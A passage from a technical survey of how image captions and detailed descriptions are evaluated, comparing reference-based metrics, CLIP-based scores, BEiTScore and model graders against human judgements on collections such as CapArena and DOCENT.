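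On Pascal50S, the collection of pairwise judgements that Vedantam and colleagues used to test CIDEr, both CIDEr and SPICE agreed with people far more often when one of the two captions belonged to a different picture. For those pairs, CIDEr made the same choice as most people 98.0% of the time and SPICE 94.3%. When both captions came from models describing the right picture, which is the comparison someone choosing between two models needs, agreement fell to 64.9% for CIDEr and to chance level, 49.5%, for SPICE.

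While developing BEiTScore, Gomes and colleagues found that leaving out a stage of training on pairs of captions barely changed the metric's correlation with human ratings. They conclude that the usual collections of human ratings mostly test whether a short caption fits the picture overall, and that correlation with them is not enough to judge a metric.

### Detailed descriptions

Cheng and colleagues compared metrics with the pairwise human votes in CapArena. For metrics that produce scores, they counted small differences as ties, using a threshold that gave about as many ties as the human votes. The table shows some of their results. The last column converts their Kendall's tau for the ranking of models into a count of model pairs, out of the 91 pairs that 14 models form.

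| Metric | Caption-level agreement | Model-level agreement (Spearman) | Pairs of models in the human order, out of 91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 32.5% | -0.574 | 25 |
| CIDEr | 38.4% | -0.279 | 36 |
| LongCLIPScore | 40.0% | -0.226 | 40 |
| SPICE | 41.7% | 0.275 | 56 |
| BLEU-4 | 47.4% | 0.424 | 60 |
| Polos | 47.9% | 0.420 | 62 |
| METEOR | 57.6% | 0.785 | 72 |
| Output length | 58.5% | 0.710 | 72 |
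| GPT-4o as grader | 62.8% | 0.930 | 82 |
| GPT-4o as grader, with a reference | 62.7% | 0.943 | 84 |
| Another human rater | 68.3% | – | – |

Random guessing would match about 41.5% of the votes if a tenth of them were ties. CIDEr and CLIPScore fall below that, so they must tend to give the higher score to the description that people liked less. CLIPScore did worst on votes between models far apart in the human ranking, where the choice should have been easiest. It matched 26.6% of those votes, compared with 35.5% of votes between models close together. Polos, the best single metric on Flickr8k-Expert, ranked only 62 of the 91 pairs of models in the same order as people did.

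Always picking the longer description ("output length") beats every metric above it in the table on caption-level agreement, though it beats METEOR only slightly. A new metric for detailed descriptions therefore needs to beat a word count before its agreement with people is good evidence that it works.

GPT-4o did best at both levels. When it was given a human description as well as the picture, its caption-level agreement barely changed, and it put two more pairs of models in the right order. At least on these everyday photographs, the reference added little once the grader had the picture.

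A metric could agree with human raters more often than the 68.3% rate at which they agree with each other. Ignoring ties, if 80% of raters shared the majority view on every pair, two raters would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a metric that always picked the majority's choice would match 80% of votes. If raters were instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the others, the best possible metric would match only 68%. GPT-4o could therefore be about 5 to 17 percentage points below the maximum.

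### How a consistent bias changes the ranking

Suppose people compare each pair of models A, B and C 100 times and rank the models in that order. One metric reverses 30 of A's wins over B, perhaps because B writes longer descriptions, and matches every other vote. A second metric disagrees with a random 30% of all votes.

| Comparison | Human votes | Biased metric | Metric with random errors (expected) |
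|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60–40 | 30–70 | 54–46 |
| A against C | 80–20 | 80–20 | 62–38 |
| B against C | 70–30 | 70–30 | 58–42 |
| Votes matched | – | 90% | 70% |

The biased metric matches far more human votes but wrongly ranks B first. The less accurate metric makes random errors, which shrink every lead without reversing it, so it gives the right ranking if there are enough comparisons.

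To measure this bias in real metrics, Cheng and colleagues compared each model's win rate according to a metric with its win rate according to people. The average difference was 8.2% for METEOR and 4.4% for GPT-4o. Output length, used as a metric, was particularly biased. METEOR's larger bias helps explain why it comes within about five points of GPT-4o on single votes but misorders 19 pairs of models, while GPT-4o misorders nine.

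METEOR still did much better than the other dominant metrics in the table. When the researchers ranked models by their METEOR scores on DOCCI instead of counting wins, the correlation with the human ranking rose to 0.859. This is probably because METEOR favours recall, and DOCCI's long references contain many words that a detailed description can match. The result shows that a reference-based metric need not fail on long texts.

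Some of METEOR's success may come from length, however, because a longer description has more chances to match a word in the reference. METEOR also agreed less than BLEU with human ratings of descriptiveness on LongCap-Arena, where people rated long captions for several qualities. *ITIScore* (Xu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports a tau-b of 11.2 for METEOR and 30.3 for BLEU.

### The same metric on different pictures and models

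Ananthram and colleagues tested the same metrics on CapArena and on DOCENT's artwork descriptions. On CapArena, ranking models by length had a correlation of 0.710 with the human ranking. On DOCENT, length had a correlation of -0.160 with overall quality, in line with the students' slight preference for shorter descriptions. The first figure describes a ranking of models and the second describes pairs of descriptions, so the size of the gap means little. The share of human judgements that each metric matched is a fairer comparison:

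| Metric | CapArena | DOCENT, overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Output length | 58.7% | 38.0% |
| METEOR | 57.6% | 44.8% |
| CIDEr | 38.4% | 37.8% |
| SPICE | 41.7% | 58.5% |
| CLIPScore | 32.5% | 53.5% |
| GPT-5 as grader, with image and reference | 62.1% | 67.2% |

METEOR beats SPICE by 16 points on CapArena but loses to it by 14 on DOCENT. A researcher with only one of these collections could reasonably recommend either metric, depending on which collection it was.

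Length can predict quality only if the better descriptions in a test happen to be longer. On DOCENT, the longer descriptions tended to have more mistakes, and length had almost no correlation with omissions. CapArena and DOCENT differ in several ways that could explain this. CapArena has 14 models and DOCENT has four. About 95% of CapArena's pictures show fewer than two people, compared with 52% of DOCENT's. DOCENT's raters also had a museum's description to compare against, while CapArena's did not. Because the collections differ in all these ways at once, the results don't show which difference matters most.

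The choice of models alone could considerably change how well a score agrees with human rankings. LongCLIPScore, a version of CLIPScore for longer texts, correlated negatively with the human ranking on CapArena. In *MONET*, LongCLIP similarity was consistent with the human ranking, but that study compared only a few caption sources, and people preferred the longer captions.

A wide range of model quality also makes ranking easier. A metric that separates five strong models from five weak ones, but orders the models within each group at random, would have an average Spearman correlation of 0.76 with the true ranking. It would still be useless for choosing between two strong models.

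Recent results fit this pattern. Xu and colleagues had 15 people rate each caption from ten models, ranging from an early LLaVA to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. With GPT-5 as the grader, tau-b for single long captions was between 45 and 50, depending on the quality rated, while the Spearman correlation for the ranking of models was above 0.9. *VCap* (2026) compares five strong captioning models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 500 images. Given two captions, its automatic score and the human verdict favored the same one in 61.1% of cases on average, compared with 50% for guessing. People reached that verdict by checking errors and omissions that another model had proposed, so they may never have considered problems that the model missed.

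### Whose ratings?

Agreement can depend on who the raters are, even when the texts are the same. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) tested language models as graders on SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries. Three experts and five crowd workers had separately rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The largest model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowd workers'.

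One crowd worker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowd workers were not answering at random. The grader's weakness alone does not explain why it failed to predict their ratings. The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the grader did, and using a model 64 times larger raised agreement with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but left agreement with the crowd close to zero.

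Narayanan then measured how much of the variation in the ratings depended on which of 16 systems had written the summary:

η² = variation between the systems' average ratings / total variation

For the experts, this share was between 18% and 34%, depending on the quality rated. For the crowd workers it was about 1%, which is what chance would produce. Their ratings depended more on which article was being summarized. The crowd workers were consistent with one another, so a check of rater agreement would have missed that their ratings could not show which system wrote better summaries.

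The procedure may explain some of the difference between the experts and the crowd workers, so the experiment doesn't show that experts are better raters. The experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's scores before the second, while the crowd workers rated once and alone. The raters were also judging summaries, and crowd workers may judge an image description quite differently when they can see the picture. Still, the finding is a reason to be careful with any agreement figure that combines several kinds of rater or is reported without identifying them.

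Narayanan examined 13 collections that researchers use to validate graders and found that only SummEval allows the same check for individual texts. DOCENT, by Ananthram and colleagues, offers a smaller check for image descriptions, in which an art historian who writes accessible descriptions for a museum repeated 30 of the students' comparisons. The students' judgements correlated with the expert's at 0.73 on mistakes, but only at 0.50 on omissions and 0.49 on overall quality. A metric that matched the students perfectly would therefore still often rank two descriptions differently from the expert.

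## Would more, longer or better reference captions solve the problem?

Most COCO pictures have five references of about ten words each, written by people who had no particular reader in mind. If these limitations are why the scores agree so poorly with human ratings, researchers could keep the method and improve the references. They have tried collecting more captions per picture, longer captions, and descriptions by experts. Each change corrects a real fault, but none produces a reference containing every true detail.

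### More references

To find out how many references are enough, Vedantam and colleagues collected 120 captions for each of 50 photographs. They scored 179 pairs of candidate captions against sets of 1 to 100 references. A metric was right if it gave the higher score to the candidate that people had found more similar to the references. The single-word version of ROUGE was right 63% of the time with one reference and 77% with five. ROUGE and CIDEr kept improving up to about 50 references and then began to level off.

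BLEU improved over the first ten references but then got worse. BLEU counts a match with any one reference, so each new reference adds a chance of matching a poor one.

The researchers then collected 50 captions for each of 1,000 photographs and 500 clip-art scenes. With 48 references, CIDEr gave the higher score to the caption people preferred in 84% of pairs in both collections. With the five references usual at the time, single-word BLEU matched people's preference in 76% of photograph pairs and ROUGE in 74%. Part of the rise to 84% comes from the change of metric. On the harder photograph pairs, in which both captions came from captioning systems, CIDEr matched people's preference only 72.2% of the time.

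A further test suggests that a lack of references was no longer the main problem. With the same 24 references for each photograph, people picked the right winner 90% of the time and CIDEr 82%. Much of CIDEr's remaining error must therefore come from how it compares texts.

All these figures measure similarity to what most people wrote, not accuracy. The caption writers were asked for descriptions that other people were likely to give. More references provide a better sample of typical descriptions, but they don't show whether an unusual statement is true.

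Suppose only one of 50 writers mentions the green jacket in the doughnut photograph. A candidate caption that mentions it becomes more similar to that writer's reference and slightly less similar to the other 49, so its CIDEr score will probably fall. BLEU would give the caption credit for the jacket, but it would also give credit for repeating a mistake that only one writer made.

COCO's 40-caption subset shows how much five references miss. When Chen and colleagues scored an additional human caption for each picture, BLEU-1, which counts only single words, was 0.663 against five references and 0.880 against 40. So roughly a third of the words in another person's caption were missing from all five references, and about an eighth from all 40. Some of these would be different words for the same thing.

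The subset contains about a fifth of the dataset's captions but covers 3% of its pictures. Even so, under the simple probability model used earlier, a detail that one writer in fifty would mention has a 45% chance of appearing in none of the 40 references.

### Longer references

The captions in Densely Captioned Images (DCI) are long because they describe each image part by part. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) explains that a program called Segment Anything split each image into parts, and people described each part in detail. *A Picture is Worth More Than 77 Text Tokens* (2023), which presents the collection, reports an average of 1,282 tokens per image across 7,805 images. Much of this text consists of separate descriptions of parts, which often overlap and don't read as a continuous whole. Researchers who need a coherent reference therefore tend to use only the description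 of the whole image, which averages about 133 words.

Onoe, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *DOCCI*, wanted descriptions that distinguished similar pictures. One researcher and their family took the photographs, including groups showing the same cats in different poses or different numbers of green apples on a table. Pilot studies showed that writing a detailed description from scratch tired even expert annotators, so the team split the work into three stages. Annotators wrote short notes on the main objects, combined them into a draft, and then added details such as colours, textures and relations.

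To test the descriptions, the team gave people one description and five similar photographs, and people picked the right photograph 97.1% of the time. The descriptions evidently contain details that distinguish similar pictures, but they may still be incomplete, because a single distinctive detail can be enough to identify a picture.

In *ImageInWords* (Garg, Burns and colleagues, 2024), a VLM described each object in an image, and annotators corrected and expanded the descriptions. The VLM then drafted a description of the whole image, which up to three annotators revised in turn. Later annotators saw both the model's draft and the previous person's version without knowing which was which. As the work went on, the team retrained the VLM on the finished descriptions to improve its drafts.

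The table compares these collections with DOCENT, the set of artwork descriptions, using counts by Ananthram and colleagues.

| Collection | Who wrote the references | Average words | Average objects, attributes and relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOCCI | crowd workers, in three stages | 122 | 66 |
| DCI | crowd workers, with the image split into parts | 133 | 71 |
| ImageInWords | crowd workers, revising a VLM's drafts | 193 | 113 |
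| DOCENT | museum experts | 251 | 161 |

Garg and colleagues also used their procedure to write new descriptions for pictures from DCI and DOCCI, and raters compared these with the originals. For DCI, raters found the new description more comprehensive 71% of the time and the original 10% of the time. For DOCCI, the figures were 52% and 10%. The new descriptions also did better on hallucinations, by 47% to 5% for DCI and 47% to 12% for DOCCI. So even careful descriptions of more than a hundred words had left out things that other people noticed, and some contained errors.

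Longer references do stop metrics from penalising a description just for being long. Onoe and colleagues fine-tuned the same VLM on COCO and on DOCCI, then scored both versions against DOCCI's references. The COCO version's descriptions averaged 15 words and had a CIDEr score of 0.0, while the DOCCI version's averaged 122 words and scored 16.0.

A model can still gain points by learning to write like the reference writers. LLaVA-1.5, which was not trained on DOCCI, scored only 6.4. Human raters saw much less difference between LLaVA-1.5 and the model trained on DOCCI. They judged the DOCCI-trained model more accurate in 34% of comparisons and LLaVA-1.5 in 32%, and slightly preferred the DOCCI-trained model's coverage. CIDEr also ranked models poorly in CapArena, which used DOCCI's references.

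Long references take too long to collect in large numbers. DOCCI has one description per picture, and Onoe and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of reference affects the scores. Garg and colleagues estimate that one annotator needs about 800 seconds to write a description of about 170 words. At that rate, 50 independent descriptions of one picture would take about 11 hours.

### Expert references

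DOCENT's references come from the US National Gallery of Art, which provides them for people who cannot see the works. They cover clothing, posture, gaze and the relative positions of figures. They are long partly because the pictures contain nearly twice as many people as pictures in comparable collections.

Experts also have a clear idea of what the reader needs. One description opens with a bird in flight, its hooked beak wide open and its wings held high, carrying a green and white fish in its talons. It then describes the hazy landscape and, finally, the direction the bird is moving. If a model leaves out the fish, comparing its answer with this reference reveals an omission that probably matters to the intended reader.

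Expert descriptions still don't show how much each omission matters. DOCENT's student raters often disagreed about omissions even when they could see the gallery's description. A description written for accessibility would also be a poor standard for judging a text with another purpose, such as an auction catalogue entry.

### When the reference is incomplete or wrong

Models now report details that human reference writers overlook. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a photograph shows a curly-haired dog lying by a tree. The human description mentions the dog's bone, its red leash and the dead leaves on the grass. GPT-4o's description also includes part of a house in the background. A metric that uses only the reference would treat the house as unsupported. *Vision Language Model-based Caption Evaluation Method Leveraging Visual Context Extraction* (Maeda, Kurita and colleagues, 2024)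 also notes that VLMs can write high-quality descriptions that don't resemble the references.

VELA is a metric for long descriptions that uses the picture as well as a reference, and its errors show how often references cause trouble for such a metric. *VELA* presents the metric together with LongCap-Arena, whose references come from DCI. A small language model processes the candidate and the reference, while a version of CLIP for long texts compares the candidate with the picture. A final step, trained on human ratings, combines the results into scores for descriptiveness, relevance (how accurately the text matches the picture) and fluency.

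The researchers checked 206 test samples with three scores each and found 25 scores that differed from the human rating by at least one step on a five-point scale. They attributed 12 of these errors to references that lacked detail or accuracy and three to over-reliance on references, meaning that VELA gave the reference priority over the picture. References were therefore involved in 15 of the 25 errors, but over-reliance affected only about 0.5% of all scores. A metric without VELA's training on human ratings might over-rely on references more often.

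The reference helped in another failure, where it described a white building in detail while the candidate called it only "a grand white building". People rated the candidate's descriptiveness at 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, but VELA gave it 0.89. The part of VELA that uses the reference would have given 0.75 on its own, closer to the human rating.

The paper also tests VELA and GPT-4o with and without references. The table shows how well their scores agreed with human ratings on two test sets, measured by Kendall's tau-c times 100. Each cell gives the result without references first, then the result with them.

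| Grader and test set | Descriptiveness | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| VELA, set A | 54.3 → 56.4 | 36.1 → 40.0 | 56.4 → 57.4 |
| VELA, set B | 46.4 → 54.0 | 44.4 → 52.3 | 33.4 → 39.0 |
| GPT-4o, set A | 54.1 → 47.0 | 36.8 → 26.2 | 20.9 → 35.4 |
| GPT-4o, set B | 43.6 → 46.9 | 37.3 → 30.4 | 25.2 → 25.1 |

References improved all six of VELA's results but reduced GPT-4o's agreement on relevance in both sets. This may be because VELA learned from human ratings how much weight to give a reference, while GPT-4o had only a prompt and may have treated statements missing from the reference as errors. The size of the effect is uncertain because GPT-4o's results varied considerably between runs.

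VELA's gains in descriptiveness may also come partly from how the researchers collected the ratings. To help raters judge how much detail a description needed, the researchers showed them the picture divided into parts by Segment Anything. The DCI writers had used the same program, so the raters and the reference writers may have paid attention to the same details.

Maeda and colleagues ran a similar test with short references and LLaVA-1.5 as the grader. On model-written captions that people had rated for Kasai and colleagues, adding the references raised the grader's correlation with human recall scores from 0.08 to 0.12 and lowered its correlation with precision scores from 0.44 to 0.42. Agreement rose on Composite but fell on Flickr8k-Expert and Pascal50S. These changes are small and the model is old, so the test mainly shows that adding short references to the picture does not reliably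 improve a grader.

### References written by models

Using a model to write the references would make long ones easy to produce. DetailCaps, another collection that Ananthram and colleagues list, has model-written references averaging 154 words. But any mistake in such a reference is treated as correct when candidates are graded. If the reference for the doughnut photograph includes the invented milkshake, a candidate that repeats the mistake gains precision, and one that correctly leaves it out loses recall.

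In 2024, model-written descriptions were clearly less reliable than the best human ones. Garg and colleagues' raters judged the human descriptions better on hallucinations in 65% of comparisons with GPT-4V, and judged GPT-4V's better in 6%. Newer models make fewer errors, and GPT-4o matched DOCCI's writers in CapArena. But a low error rate doesn't make a model's descriptions reliable references if the graded model makes the same mistakes. If half of a candidate's false statements also appear in a reference written by a related model, the metric will accept that half as correct, however few there are.

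Human revision reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that a model's draft may steer annotators towards certain objects or phrases. Annotators can delete an invented object when they notice it, but they may not think to add a real one that the draft omits. A model that overlooks the same kinds of objects would then lose no points for leaving them out.

### The case for keeping references

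Ananthram and colleagues argue that the right way to describe an image often depends on the task, which the image itself does not show. This is partly why they chose a reference-based metric. A prompt could specify that posture and gaze matter, but an expert reference shows which figure's gaze matters in a particular painting.

References also help when a grader cannot make out part of the picture. Cheng and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro read a clock as about 1:53 when it showed about 1:07, and that GPT-4o mini described tomato slices as decorated shields. A grader with the same weaknesses could accept either mistake. If the reference gives the correct time, a grader can catch the clock error without reading the clock. GPT-4o ranked models in CapArena only slightly better with a reference, so the benefit may be small for easier pictures.

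A grader that works without a human reference may also make the same mistakes as the model it grades. Ananthram and colleagues warn that this can happen when both rely on similar components, and that it could be dangerous for people who depend on the descriptions. If a model misread one clock in three and its grader misread the same clocks in the same way, the grader would accept every wrong time. A person might misread a few clocks too, but would be unlikely to make the same mistakes as the model.

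These advantages don't require a complete reference. If a candidate contradicts a careful reference, it is probably wrong, and if it omits something that an expert put in the first sentence, the omission is probably important. When a candidate adds a detail that the reference neither supports nor contradicts, a grader has to check the picture.

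## Can similarity to the image replace the reference captions?

Reference captions can't show whether a detail they leave out is in the image, so some researchers compare descriptions with the image directly. Their best-known metric, CLIPScore, matches human judgments better than the five dominant metrics do on most collections of short captions. But it often misses small errors, and its ranking of the writers of detailed descriptions is almost the reverse of the human ranking.

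### How CLIPScore works

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, consists of two neural networks. One turns a picture into a vector of 512 numbers, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained them on 400 million pictures and accompanying texts from the web, so that a picture's vector would point in nearly the same direction as its text's vector.

Training uses batches of N picture–text pairs. For each picture, the networks should give the highest cosine similarity to the right text out of N. If s₁ is the similarity to the right text and s₂ to s_N are the similarities to the others, training reduces the quantity

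loss = −log( e^(s₁/τ) / (e^(s₁/τ) + e^(s₂/τ) + … + e^(s_N/τ)) )

where τ sets how much small differences in similarity matter. A second loss of the same form does this for each text, which should be most similar to its own picture.

*CLIPScore* turns the similarity into a metric with no further training:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

Here c is the candidate's vector and v is the picture's. In practice, the similarities ranged from about 0 to 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 gives scores from about 0 to 1.

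RefCLIPScore adds the references. If A is the CLIPScore and B is the candidate's highest cosine similarity to any reference (or zero if that is negative), then

RefCLIPScore = 2AB / (A + B)

This is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A candidate with A = 0.8 and B = 0.4 scores 0.53, while an ordinary average would give 0.6.

Later metrics change how the scoring model is trained. *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Image and Video Captioning Evaluation* (Sarto, Barraco and colleagues, 2023) introduces PAC-S, which uses a version of CLIP fine-tuned on COCO's captions, with machine-generated captions and images added as further correct matches. Polos is trained on human ratings to predict a score from the image, the candidate caption and the references.

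### What the scores gained on short captions

CLIP might do well on public photographs only because they were in its training data. To test this, the CLIPScore team collected 250 personal photographs that nobody had posted online and had two captioning systems describe each one. For 86% of the photographs, CLIPScore gave the higher score to the caption that most of the three raters preferred. Always choosing the shorter caption would have matched the majority's preference 72% of the time, and the raters agreed with one another 93% of the time.

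CLIPScore also works where suitable references don't exist. On 2,800 ratings of image descriptions from Twitter, its tau-c was 48.4, compared with 15 for the best text-only metric, which had to use the tweet's text as a reference. PAC-S improved on CLIPScore by about three points on Flickr8k-Expert and two on Composite.

CLIPScore's advantage disappears when a caption depends on information outside the picture. In a test with captions for *New York Times* photographs, raters chose the caption closer to the published one. METEOR matched their choices 93% of the time and CLIPScore 65%. For a picture of a room, CLIPScore gave a higher score to "The dining room at Elle Decor", while the raters chose a caption that named the Junior League of New York, which had organised a tour of the home. The raters' task gave METEOR an advantage, but no metric could have derived the league's name from the picture.

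### Captions that differ by a few words

Ahmadi and Agrawal (2023), in *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics*, tested whether such metrics distinguish a true caption from a false one that shares most of its words. They started with questions about pictures, choosing ones a VLM had answered wrongly. They then used a language model to turn each question into two sentences, one with the VLM's wrong answer and one with the right answer from people, which produced 38,383 pairs.

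CLIPScore failed to score the true sentence higher in 46.3% of pairs, PAC-S in 46.8%, and UMIC, a metric built on a different model, in 46.0%. Guessing would fail in 50%, and people chose the wrong sentence in 15.4% of a sample of 2,000 pairs.

Ahmadi and Agrawal checked 100 of the "wrong" answers and found that ten were actually right. Even if the metrics had failed on every pair with one of these answers, they would still have failed on about 40% of the other pairs.

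CLIPScore did far better on FOIL, but FOIL's false captions name an object that isn't in the picture, while a VLM's wrong answers often name something that is in it. For example, a VLM asked about the colour of a person's yellow trousers might answer "red" because there is a red car nearby. A metric that only checks whether the words suit the picture would accept that answer.

In an extreme example from the paper, a picture of a giraffe on brown grass, CLIPScore gave "The color of the grass is brown" 0.405 and "The color of the grass is giraffe" 0.736 (both rescaled to 0–1). Across 23,841 such sets, both CLIPScore and PAC-S gave higher average scores to sentences that ended with the name of an object in the picture than to the true ones.

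### Why one vector is not enough

CLIP's training does little to teach it grammar. The other captions in a batch mostly describe unrelated pictures, so a few distinctive words are usually enough to identify the right caption. If a painting shows two men and the one in a blue robe is pouring water, CLIP has to distinguish its caption from captions about tennis or pizza, but rarely from one that says the other man is pouring.

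Ahmadi and Agrawal's results fit this explanation. When they shuffled the words of true sentences, CLIPScore did not score the original higher than the shuffled version in 34% of cases, and PAC-S did not in 43%. Scrambled sentences that named three objects in the picture had a higher average CLIPScore than grammatical sentences that named two. CLIPScore also ranked the negated version of a true sentence above the original 41% of the time.

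Winoground, a set of puzzles written by experts, tests word order more strictly. Each puzzle has two pictures and two captions with the same words in a different order, and a metric must pick the right caption for each picture and the right picture for each caption. People solve 85.5% of the puzzles and guessing would solve 16.7%, but in tests by Gomes and colleagues CLIPScore solved only 8.5%. It can do worse than guessing because two captions with the same words may have almost the same vector. The picture closer to that vector then scores higher with both captions, so one of the two matches must be wrong.

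The loss also doesn't give the size of a score a fixed meaning. Adding 0.1 to all the similarities in the formula would leave the loss unchanged, so training teaches CLIP which text fits a picture best, not how well it fits. *Human-Grounded Calibration for Long-Text Image-Text Congruence in Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that these similarities fall in too narrow a range to track partial mismatches in long texts, and proposes adjusting them to match human judgements.

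CLIP's text input is also limited to 77 tokens, or roughly 60 words, so the score ignores about half of an average DOCCI description.

Extending the limit on text length helps only partly. LongCLIPScore accepts longer texts but still did poorly on CapArena. *SPECS* (2025) presents a CLIP-based metric trained to give more specific captions higher scores as long as the picture supports them. In tests by Gomes and colleagues, it gave the true version of a long description the higher score 71.8% of the time, slightly more often than the LongCLIPScore versions did. But its tau-c on Composite's short captions was only 24.1, compared with 51.8 for CLIPScore.

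### Two opposite conclusions about long descriptions

Two papers from March 2025 disagree about whether these metrics work on longer texts. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* concludes that they "still maintain a high degree of reliability", and that versions without references are generally preferable. Cheng and colleagues conclude from CapArena that most metrics designed for short captions, including CLIPScore, "fail entirely" on detailed ones.

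The survey bases its conclusion on average scores. When the VLM IDEFICS-3 switched from brief captions to descriptions nearly nine times as long, its CIDEr score collapsed, but its score on PAC-S++, a newer version of PAC-S, fell only from 0.710 to 0.697. The survey treats this stability as a sign of reliability, but a useless metric that gave every description 0.7 would be even more stable. PAC-S++ also has CLIP's length limit, so its score may have held steady partly because it left out about half of each long answer.

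Most of the survey's "long" captions were also fairly short. Five of the six VLMs averaged under 50 words with their default prompts, so most of their answers would have fitted within CLIP's limit. CapArena's human descriptions were more than twice that length, and GPT-4o's were similarly long.

The most important difference is that only Cheng and colleagues had people judge the long texts. The survey also compared metrics with human ratings, but only for short captions, and it calls for new tests with longer ones. The survey's results are good evidence that CLIP-based scores don't collapse when captions grow from ten words to 40. CapArena is the better guide for choosing between VLMs that write detailed descriptions. In CapArena, CLIPScore's ranking of models correlated negatively with the human ranking.

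Cheng and colleagues say the failure occurs because models like CLIP can't match the fine details of a long description to the picture. That would explain a correlation near zero but not a clearly negative one. The length limit may explain why it is negative. The better models in CapArena tended to write more, and the first 60 words of a long description may cover only one part of the scene, while a weaker model's short answer may summarise all of it.

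### BEiTScore

Gomes and colleagues designed BEiTScore, published in May 2026, to fix several of these faults. It uses BEiT-3, a model that processes the words and the parts of the picture together, so it can connect "blue" with a particular robe before computing one score. They took a version of BEiT-3 that could already answer questions about pictures and trained it further in two stages.

In the first stage, the model learned to tell true captions from false ones, many of them long. A language model wrote some of the false captions by changing objects, actions, numbers or positions. Others had shuffled or repeated words, or were true captions of similar pictures. In the second stage, the model learned to predict human ratings.

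The table compares the larger version of BEiTScore with CLIPScore and with EXPERT, the VLM trained to grade captions. VALSE is another set of true and false captions, in which the false ones get details wrong, such as counts, positions and who is doing what.

| Test | CLIPScore | EXPERT | BEiTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k-Expert (tau-c) | 52.3 | 56.7 | 60.2 |
| Composite (tau-c) | 51.8 | 61.8 | 59.5 |
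| VALSE (accuracy) | 64.2% | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| Winoground (puzzles solved) | 8.5% | 28.3% | 34.5% |
| Size (millions of parameters) | 151 | 13,351 | 675 |

BEiTScore roughly matches a grader 20 times its size with about a thirtieth of the computation. The false captions in its training were important, since without the first stage its accuracy on long descriptions with planted errors fell from 90.7% to 73.7%. UMIC also processes words and picture together but still failed on 46% of Ahmadi and Agrawal's pairs, so this is evidently not enough without such training.

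However, two thirds of the Winoground puzzles remain unsolved, and the evidence on long descriptions is incomplete. Most of the planted errors were of kinds that BEiTScore had been trained on, so a VLM's own mistakes might be harder to detect. Gomes and colleagues also did not compare BEiTScore with human ratings of long descriptions, which is the test CLIPScore failed in CapArena.

In November 2026, Gomes and colleagues introduced BEiTScore++, which gives each score an interval that should contain the human rating 90% of the time. On pictures like those in its training data, the intervals contained the rating 81% to 98% of the time, depending on the collection, but less often on unfamiliar kinds of picture. If the intervals for two captions overlap heavily, a user has little reason to trust the order of their scores.

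### A metric without references is also a model

A more accurate metric would still face an objection from Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*. A system that generates text can be thought of as a function that scores every possible output for a given input, together with a search for the output with the highest score. A reference-free metric also scores outputs for a given input. Adding a search turns it into a generator:

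best output = the text y that maximises M(x, y)

where x is the input and M is the metric. By the metric's own standard, no system can beat this generator. Developers can therefore raise their scores by searching harder for texts that the metric likes, without building a better system. They can't do this directly with a reference-based metric, because they don't have the test references.

Deutsch and colleagues tried such searches on two translation metrics and one summarisation metric. In one example, the German source says that a man isn't ill but has a bad hangover. The German word for "hangover" also means "tomcat", and the translation that maximised the metric Prism-src says that he has "only one powerful cat". It scored −0.4, well above the human translation's −1.6. On another metric, choosing the highest-scoring of several translations beat the best competing German–English system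 by 38%. The outputs of these searches were often average or worse on reference-based metrics.

The argument also predicts that a metric will give higher scores to systems whose outputs resemble its own. To test this, the researchers replaced the human references with each metric's own best outputs and measured how similar other systems' outputs were to them. These similarities correlated with the three metrics' scores at averages of 0.95, 0.92 and 0.88. A system better than the metric's underlying model could therefore lose points for its improvements.

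These results don't show how much harm the bias does. Deutsch and colleagues judged quality with reference-based metrics because new human ratings would have cost too much. They also discuss an earlier study of Prism-src by Sweta Agrawal and colleagues, which found no sign that systems resembling the metric ranked higher than they deserved.

Deutsch and colleagues did not test image captions, but the search would be easy to run with CLIPScore. A developer could have a VLM write 50 descriptions of each test picture and submit the one with the highest score. If all 50 were equally good and their scores differed only by random error, with a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest score would be about 0.07 above the average. That is about the same as the gap in the survey's results between the human captions (0.782) and those of the 2015 system Show and Tell (0.715).

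Bias against human writing is harder to establish for captions. In the same results, ten of the 12 sets of VLM captions had a higher CLIPScore than the human captions. Without human ratings of those captions, nobody can tell whether CLIPScore was too low for the human captions or the VLMs wrote better ones.

Deutsch and colleagues recommend collecting human references to measure progress and using reference-free metrics only to diagnose how a system behaves. The limits of references make this advice hard to follow for detailed descriptions. It is easier to follow when the aim is to find captions that need checking, because a developer who isn't competing on the metric has no reason to search for captions that score highly.

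## How reliable are language and vision models as graders?

A *model grader* is a language model or VLM prompted to score a description or choose the better of two, a method also called LLM-as-a-judge or VLM-as-a-judge. On most tests, model graders agree with people more often than older metrics do, and GPT-4o ranked the models in CapArena in almost the same order as people did. Model graders are less reliable at judging whether a particular description is true. In tests from 2026, leading models missed many planted errors, tended to overrate their own captions, and often chose the more detailed of two answers when that answer was wrong.

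### What the grader receives

The earliest graders received only text. In CLAIR, from 2023, a language model receives the reference captions and the candidate, then returns a score and a reason. LLaVA-Bench, also from 2023, is a set of questions about pictures. It used GPT-4 in a similar way, with a written description in place of each picture.

A language model can match meanings that word overlap misses. *FLEUR* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2024) reports that CLAIR's tau-c on Composite was 61.0, compared with 40.3 for SPICE. But a text-only grader can't check details that its references leave out. In one of the paper's examples, a candidate correctly mentions a surfer's black clothing, but the references mention only a blue surfboard, and CLAIR gave the candidate 0.2 out of 1. Another candidate describes a skier about to go down a mountain, while the references describe someone standing on top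 with raised arms. CLAIR gave that candidate 0.8, although the person had no skis.

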